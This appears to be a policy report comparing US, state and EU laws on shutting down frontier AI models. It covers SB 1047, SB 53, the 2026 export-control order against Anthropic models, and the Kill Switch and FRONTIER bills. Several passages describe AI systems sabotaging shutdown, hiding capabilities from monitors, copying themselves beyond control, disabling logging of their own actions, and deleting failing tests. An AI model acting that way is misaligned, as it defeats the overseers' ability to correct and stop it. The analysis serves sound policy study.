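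The other two conditions are harder to meet. The object to be stopped is clear only while the model stays on known servers, including those of the developer's cloud partners. It becomes unclear if someone steals a copy, or if an AI agent has started programs on other companies' computers that keep running after the model stops. Nobody has defined a safe state for a model with thousands of different uses. Cutting off all access resembles a category 0 stop, and might leave a company with only half of its customer records moved to a new database. A category 1 stop might refuse new tasks, let running ones reach a safe point to pause, and then cut off access. But the developer often doesn't know what those tasks are, and if the model is causing the harm, letting it continue could make things worse.

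## What did California's SB 1047 mean by full shutdown, and did later laws keep it?

SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models, used "full shutdown" to mean that a developer stops training such a model and stops running every copy it controls. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since passed frontier-model laws that require developers to publish safety plans, but neither law seems to require developers to be able to shut a model down.

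### The duty before training

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would have cost more than $100 million at cloud computing prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would only have risen with inflation.

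These thresholds were well above anything on the market. In June 2024, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for lawmakers about to vote on the bill.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. The duty would therefore have applied to models that nobody outside the company had used, including one that misbehaved during an internal test. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers only systems that a company offers to others.

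The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and to publish a redacted copy. Knight Capital's lack of such a plan had proved costly. But the developer could have chosen the conditions itself. It could, for example, have promised to shut down only after its model had killed someone, and the attorney general would then have had to argue that the protocol fell short of reasonable care.

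The bill set no response time beyond "promptly" and did not require a trial shutdown. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer complied with the bill, including the shutdown duty. An auditor could hardly have confirmed that a shutdown would be prompt without seeing some kind of test, so the audits might have led developers to run one anyway.

### Weighing the damage

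A developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. For example, if an electricity company used the model to balance its grid, the developer might have cut off everyone else first and given the company an hour to switch to its backup system.

The clause required the developer only to consider the risk, not to do this. It also applied only "when enacting" a shutdown, which is a bad time to find out who depends on the model. Still, it was the closest the bill came to the idea of a safe state. The committee's June summary of the bill did not mention the clause, so legislators probably added it later.

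A developer could read the clause as a reason to delay a shutdown. If a model was helping to attack one water company while running the billing of another, the clause did not specify whether stopping the attack should weigh more than keeping the billing running.

### The companies that own the computers

The bill placed a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters, mainly cloud companies. A cluster counted if fast connections linked its machines and it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

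When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the computing cluster's operator had to find out who the customer was and whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or run models under the customer's control.

This second duty covered some models that the first one missed. For example, if a company rented a huge cluster to run a modified copy of somebody else's open-weights model, the original developer couldn't stop that copy, but the cloud company could switch off the machines. The duty did not apply to customers who rented less computing power, and running a model takes far less than training one, so a thief could have run a stolen copy while staying below the limit.

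### How the definition shrank

The final definition was much narrower than the bill's definition in spring 2024. The text that the California Legislature published on 8 April defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". A person meant any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Read literally, this would have required a developer that published its model's weights to have a way to stop the model on every private computer running it.

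Developers of open models objected strongly that this was impossible, and the next versions dealt with the problem in different ways.

| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop | Copies held by others |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | The model, all copies and all derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Apparently included |
| 5 June 2024 | The same, on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster | Excluded, unless they ran on such a cluster under a negotiated licence |
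| Committee version, 18 June 2024 | Training, the model, and the derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded, because unmodified copies counted as derivatives |
| Final text, August 2024 | Training, and the model and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded |

The 5 June version of SB 1047 exempted a model from the shutdown requirement if it was obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. Ordinary open-source licences fit this description because anyone can accept them by downloading the files. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a MultiState newsletter on state legislation, says the exception responded to fears that only closed models could meet the requirement.

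The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted these comments and replaced the exclusions with a test of whether the developer controls the copy. It also explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model, so the model itself did not need one. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

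The final text did not define "controlled". A developer clearly controls the copies of its model on its own servers. It is less clear whether it controls a copy that a bank runs in the bank's own cloud account, under a contract that lets the developer withdraw the licence. The developer could order the bank to stop running that copy but could not shut it down directly.

The August amendments also seem to have introduced a drafting mistake. They counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Developers fine-tune nearly every model before release, often for much less, and on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court would probably still have applied the shutdown duty to the developer, because the legislature evidently meant the threshold to spare small companies that adapt other people's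 models.

The control test also excluded stolen and escaped copies. A developer that could not shut down stolen weights running abroad would not have breached the shutdown duty, although it might have breached its separate duty to protect the model against theft. The committee said that the bill required developers to be able to shut down "rogue models they themselves control". This fits a model that misbehaves on its developer's servers, but a model that has copied itself elsewhere is effectively outside the developer's control.

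### Opponents and supporters

Opponents of the shutdown duty were mostly worried about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later shut down. This was a good objection to the April text, but the committee had already limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, so the duty no longer applied to a copy that a programmer had downloaded.

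The amendments did not resolve a second objection, which was about liability. A developer of open weights still had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives of its model from causing catastrophic harm, and could be sued if it failed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who intends the harm, because a developer can't foresee or block every use of its model. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, opposed the bill partly for this reason. The objection would have been just as strong if the bill had not mentioned shutdown.

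CalChamber (2024) called the early bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" and wanted the federal government, rather than California, to deal with AI safety. OpenAI also argued for federal rules. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator and many AI start-ups feared the bill would stifle innovation.

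Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill in a letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation, and pointed out that it required no licence to train a model and relied on companies to assess their own risks. Over a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also backed it. After the legislature adopted some of Anthropic's suggested amendments, the company wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

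Supporters spent little time defending the shutdown duty in particular, though it is fairly easy to defend. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can already refuse requests, so the duty would mostly have required it to prepare to do so quickly. The more serious criticism is that the duty did too little, because a developer could reduce what it had to be able to stop by publishing its model, and a published model cannot be recalled.

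The bill addressed this in another clause, which would have banned developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. A developer of open weights would therefore have had to decide before release whether its model was too dangerous to lose control of. For open models, this ban arguably mattered more than the shutdown duty.

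### Penalties that depended on harm

Under the final text, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model with $200 million of computing costs, that meant up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. These penalties were available only if the violation caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

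A developer with no way to shut down its model would therefore have paid no penalty until something went wrong. An earlier version of the bill also penalized violations that did no harm, but the August 2024 amendments removed those penalties. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, presented this change as a response to concerns about premature enforcement (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

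The same amendments removed full shutdown and deletion of the model from the list of orders a court could make. Calvin said this simplified the bill and brought it closer to existing California law, under which a court can issue an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. Judges could still have granted "any other relief" they thought appropriate, which might have included a shutdown. But the final bill, while requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, did not explicitly authorize anyone to order a shutdown.

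The operator of a computing cluster could have faced a penalty even if no harm had occurred. But the maximum for a first violation was $50,000, which would have done little to deter a large cloud company.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 9. Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

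Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

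Newsom's veto message does not mention shutdown or open weights. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He wanted any such law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored whether a system is used in high-risk environments makes sense for a hiring tool, which is dangerous because of the decisions it affects. It makes less sense for a shutdown duty, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if its developer meant it to write marketing emails, and the developer needs to be able to stop it. His complaint that the bill covered only the largest models is stronger, because a small model trained on the genomes of viruses could be dangerous even if it cost far less than $100 million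 to train.

### What California passed instead

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, titled the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. Large developers must also publish reports on their models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

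The act does not require companies to be able to shut down a model, although it deals with loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A company must explain in its framework how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, and how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. It could meet the last requirement by describing either a rehearsed shutdown procedure or a committee that meets to discuss the incident.

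SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown duty, which Newsom hadn't mentioned, but kept the feature he had criticised. It still defines frontier models by the 10²⁶ operations used to train them, and it reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, called the new bill a "strategic shift" from one that had drawn criticism for heavy-handed mandates. The shutdown duty was one of those mandates, which is probably why it was dropped.

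### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a heavily rewritten one that closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks for their frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions shutdown, which the act appears to leave to each company's framework.

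The RAISE Act's main addition is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The office could perhaps ask developers to disclose how they would stop a model, but a rule requiring them to be able to shut it down would probably exceed the scope of an act about transparency.

Illinois's SB 315 seems to follow the same approach and adds independent audits. There is no clear sign that it requires a shutdown capability.

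The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to SB 1047, at least for companies that sign its safety chapter. If a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, signatories agree to keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. This implies they can withdraw a model, but the code does not require them to prove this before training or set a deadline for withdrawal. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the European Commission, but publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

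| | Shutdown capability | Safety plan |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Required of developers and operators of large clusters | Published, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Published |
| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently not required | Published |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Apparently not required | Apparently published |
| EU code of practice | Not required as such, but signatories agree to withdraw or recall a model if necessary | Sent to the Commission, with a published summary in some cases |

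### From capability to disclosure

The most obvious benefit of requiring disclosure is that such laws could pass. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* adds that structured transparency builds the evidence needed for later regulation without freezing the technology. In 2024, legislators did not know how long it takes to stop a frontier model safely, or what stopping one would break. If twenty companies had to publish their shutdown procedures, the next bill could replace "promptly" with a number of minutes. This works only if companies publish those details, and SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety.

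Disclosure laws can also be easier to enforce. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, without showing that anyone was harmed. A company that promises it can cut off its model within 15 minutes, and can't, could therefore face a penalty that SB 1047 would not have imposed before an accident.

But the company doesn't have to make that promise. SB 1047 would have set a minimum for every covered developer, while under SB 53 a developer with no shutdown procedure can comply by writing a framework that never mentions one. A careful company that publishes a precise commitment takes on more legal risk than a careless one that stays vague, so lawyers will presumably advise their clients to be vague.

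SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's shutdown duty for cloud companies. It sets no rules for the operators of computing clusters, who could often stop a model when its developer was unwilling or unable to do so. A developer's published framework can't replace that duty, because it describes what the developer would do and doesn't bind anyone else.

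## When can a government order an AI system stopped?

No federal statute in the United States expressly lets officials shut down an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved the same result by using export controls against two Anthropic models. European authorities can already stop AI systems under data protection law and the AI Act, and Congress is considering bills that would create such a power in the United States.

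### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Late that evening the company disabled both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it.

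Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse, and to a smaller group as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover technology as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department usually consults the public before adding a new control, but it can skip this step by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*,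 describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Whether the regulations allow such an order depends on what Anthropic was exporting. The model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on them would therefore mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Some outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, may also count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that merely using a model remotely is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

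Anthropic complied at once. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review.

### Why a rule on nationality stopped the models everywhere

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals. An internet address or a credit card suggests where a user is, but not their citizenship, and a French engineer working in Chicago looks like any other customer there.

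Many people also used the models through other companies' products. If an American software company had built Fable 5 into its sales platform, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, which the software company itself probably wouldn't have known. Greenberg Traurig warned that access through such integrations, or through automated agents, could also violate the controls.

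The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking passports. Cutting off all users was the only sure way to comply. An order that formally restricted one group of users therefore shut the model down worldwide. Anthropic's other models remained available, so many customers could switch to an older one.

### What had the tester found?

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the models were dangerous. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

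Anthropic replied that the method was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

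These accounts can be reconciled, because a model that can find flaws in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker. The remaining question is whether the model gives attackers anything new. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests a government could apply. Under an incremental-risk test, the government considers whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability test, it considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability.

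Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental test. The capability test is easier to apply, but nearly every frontier model would fail it. The best argument for it is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Outsiders can't tell which test the government used without seeing the letter. Hoefer notes that one report gave a different motive, concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

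### Eighteen days, and no standard

In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

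Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but criticises how the government used it. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested facts and personality conflicts. Nobody outside the government knew what finding had triggered the order, what would end it, or whether other companies' models would be treated the same way. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable cyber capabilities.

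The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. These facts made the order look worse, but they don't prove that it was retaliation. A published standard and a written finding would have let outsiders judge whether it was, and would have protected the government from the accusation if it was acting in good faith.

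Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It set up voluntary testing and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer who relied on that order had no reason to expect that the government could withdraw a model from the market.

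Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Hoefer adds that the government already has a body that evaluates frontier models before release, but no published rule about which findings lead to which restrictions.

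### What European authorities can do

Article 79 of the EU's AI Act lets national market surveillance authorities stop an AI system. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system from its national market. The Commission and the other member states then have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and the other states must also restrict the system.

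The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use, so authorities can use Article 79 to stop installed copies as well as new sales. If the supermarket chain in the CV-screening example reported the tool's low scores for applicants over 55, the authority could order the provider to switch the tool off for every employer in the country. But the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so for now the authority would struggle to find a breach of them.

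Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Somewhat oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to request mitigation measures, but to request a withdrawal, which is more drastic, it only has to find the step necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still require good evidence for a withdrawal. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request.

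Both articles concern the European market. A provider could comply by blocking users in Europe while its model runs everywhere else, since companies can identify a user's location much more easily than their nationality.

Data protection authorities acted before the AI Act existed. The GDPR lets them temporarily or permanently ban an organisation from processing personal data. In late March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th after meeting enough of them.

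The Garante's order lasted longer than the American one, but its reasons and conditions were public, so OpenAI knew what it had to change. But such an order depends on the company's cooperation. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, after they told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could apparently still reach the website.

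A data protection authority also needs data protection grounds to order a system stopped. If a model helped people build weapons without misusing anyone's personal data, the Garante would have no obvious basis for stopping it.

In Britain, campaigners and some parliamentarians have proposed letting ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, but Parliament does not appear to have adopted the idea. Such an order would not need the developer's help and could stop a stolen copy of an AI system, if officials knew where it was running. It would also shut down everything else hosted in the building, which might include a hospital's patient records system.

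### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The July 2026 sponsors' draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets initial cost and revenue thresholds that determine which companies it covers. The Department of Homeland Security would have to revise them within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors including the burden on small businesses and how developers make their models' weights available.

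The revenue threshold may leave a gap for new models. The $500 million has to come "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase refers to each model separately, a model released this year isn't covered until next year at the earliest, although people know least about how new models behave. Under that reading, Fable 5 would have been outside the law in June. If the phrase refers to all of a company's large models together, there is no such gap. The department could settle the meaning in its first revision.

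Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The accounts could be ones that either the company or the department considers a risk, and the risk could be as small as a breach of the company's terms of service.

The department would then have to consider requiring graduated responses when there is evidence of a credible risk, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The draft does not oblige the department to adopt any of these measures. The timetable is also odd, because the mandatory rules are due after 90 days but the voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are not due until after 180.

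The department could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
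- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Examples of the last kind include a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights and one that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", which the draft does not define.

None of these obviously describes the events of June 2026. Nobody had reported a death or large losses, and the jailbreak involved a person bypassing the safeguards, not a model escaping control. So the Kill Switch Act probably would not have authorised the Fable order.

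The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its model takes in about $137 million a day, roughly seven times the penalty, so paying might be cheaper than stopping. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. Companies that correct a trivial violation within 30 days would face no penalty.

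### One order, from start to finish

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages customers' servers. On 1 March, its engineers notice that the agent has turned off logging of its own actions at several companies. The developer has until 16 March to report this and does so on 8 March.

After the required consultations, the homeland security secretary decides that this was a covered incident. At 9 am on 10 March the department orders the developer to block the agent from changing anything on customers' servers, while leaving its chat functions on. The developer must carry out the order itself because the department would get no direct access to its computers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. As soon as practicable, the developer must also preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected users where it can, and confirm to the department that it has complied.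 Officials then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

If the developer thinks the agent's behaviour was a harmless bug, it has until 9 am on 12 March to petition the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the developer petitions on 12 March, the secretary has until 17 March to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer also has until 9 May to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

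The agent could therefore be stopped for a week before the developer gets an answer, and that answer would come from the official who gave the order. The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and no duty to lift it once the danger has passed.

### Two rival bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown capability but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that a broad mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another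 delay. Because one objection was enough to block the request, the outcome is little guide to how a full vote would go.

Leaving the shutdown decision to the company rules out political abuse, and the company knows its own system best. This arrangement is less helpful when the company disagrees that there is a danger. In June, for example, Anthropic thought the risk was small and would have kept Fable 5 running.

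The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not separately require developers to be able to shut their models down. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving weapons help that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

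The secretary could act before any harm occurred, and the power would cover training and internal use as well as released models. An order would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer defy it, which might include a cloud company. Unless the order says otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model.

The FRONTIER Act has much more detailed procedures than the Kill Switch Act. The secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary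 would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Trahan's summary also describes this procedure as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems designed to prevent improvised orders like the June letter. It might not, because officials could argue that they were restricting foreign access to technology rather than acting on a catastrophic risk.

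The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations of the kind found in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, while the draft Kill Switch Act has no such clause. A third proposal, the American AI Security Act, would apply even earlier, requiring developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release and generally follow its recommendations. Developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

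| | Who can order a stop | What triggers it | How it ends, or who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security, with no published standard for AI models | When the department lifts it; little court review |
| GDPR | National data protection authority | A breach of data protection law | When the company meets the conditions; courts can review |
| AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | A risky system that breaks the Act | Commission and other states can object; courts can review |
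| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A need to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | EU courts can review |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already happened | No expiry date; petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Lapses after 45 or 90 days; hearing, then courts |
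| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | Nobody in government | The company's own judgment | The company decides |

### Abuse, vague triggers and collateral damage

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Act does create a risk of abuse, because one cabinet secretary would decide whether an incident had happened, choose the response and hear the first appeal. An administration that disliked a company could keep that company's main product offline for weeks over a technicality.

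Supporters can reply that the government can already stop an AI system through export controls, as it did with Anthropic, and that a statute with defined triggers and court review would be more accountable. This is a good argument for replacing the export-control route but a weaker one for the Kill Switch Act, which would leave that route open. Officials who couldn't prove a covered incident could still send an export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act guards against abuse better because its orders expire and the secretary bears the burden of proof.

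The objection to vague triggers is strongest against the "loss-of-control scenario". AI agents that write software sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault it revealed. Nobody intended that goal, so on a literal reading this is a covered incident, which the developer would have to report and for which the department could issue an order. The requirement that orders be proportionate would prevent a shutdown over a deleted test, but developers would still have to file many reports. The department couldn't narrow the definition, because its yearly revisions would cover only which companies and systems fall under the law. Congress could fix this by requiring that the unintended goal create a serious danger.

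Paul was criticizing Kennedy's bill when he raised his concern about doctors, but the concern partly applies to the Kill Switch Act too. The Act also covers companies that run a system built on someone else's model, if they offer it to others and earn enough from it. That could include a large vendor of hospital software, but not a small clinic.

Critics also fear that a shutdown would do more harm than the incident that prompted it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this argument in its title. The June shutdown is the best available test, and customers got through it partly because Anthropic's older models kept running. The harm could be much worse if an order covered all of a company's models, or if customers had handed more of their work to the AI.

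The Kill Switch Act protects less well than it appears to against the damage that obeying an emergency order could do. The department has to consider backup systems and infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the order itself only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A simple improvement would be to require the department to weigh the damage an order would do before issuing it, unless there was no time.

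Thierer also objects that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Any minimum standard carries this risk, but it matters less for shutdown than for most safety practices because there is currently no minimum. The bill's supporters, in Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, point out that no law guarantees that a company can shut its system down. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the combination of a required shutdown capability and a federal power to use it. Thierer is more convincing when he doubts that officials could act fast enough against a cyberattack. An order that comes after an incident, a report and a consultation is better suited to preventing a repeat than to stopping the attack itself. Whether an advanced model would obey is a separate, technical question.

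### Will any of this become law?

Lieu, who now chairs the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. Bills not passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Bipartisan talks on AI safety in the Senate had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

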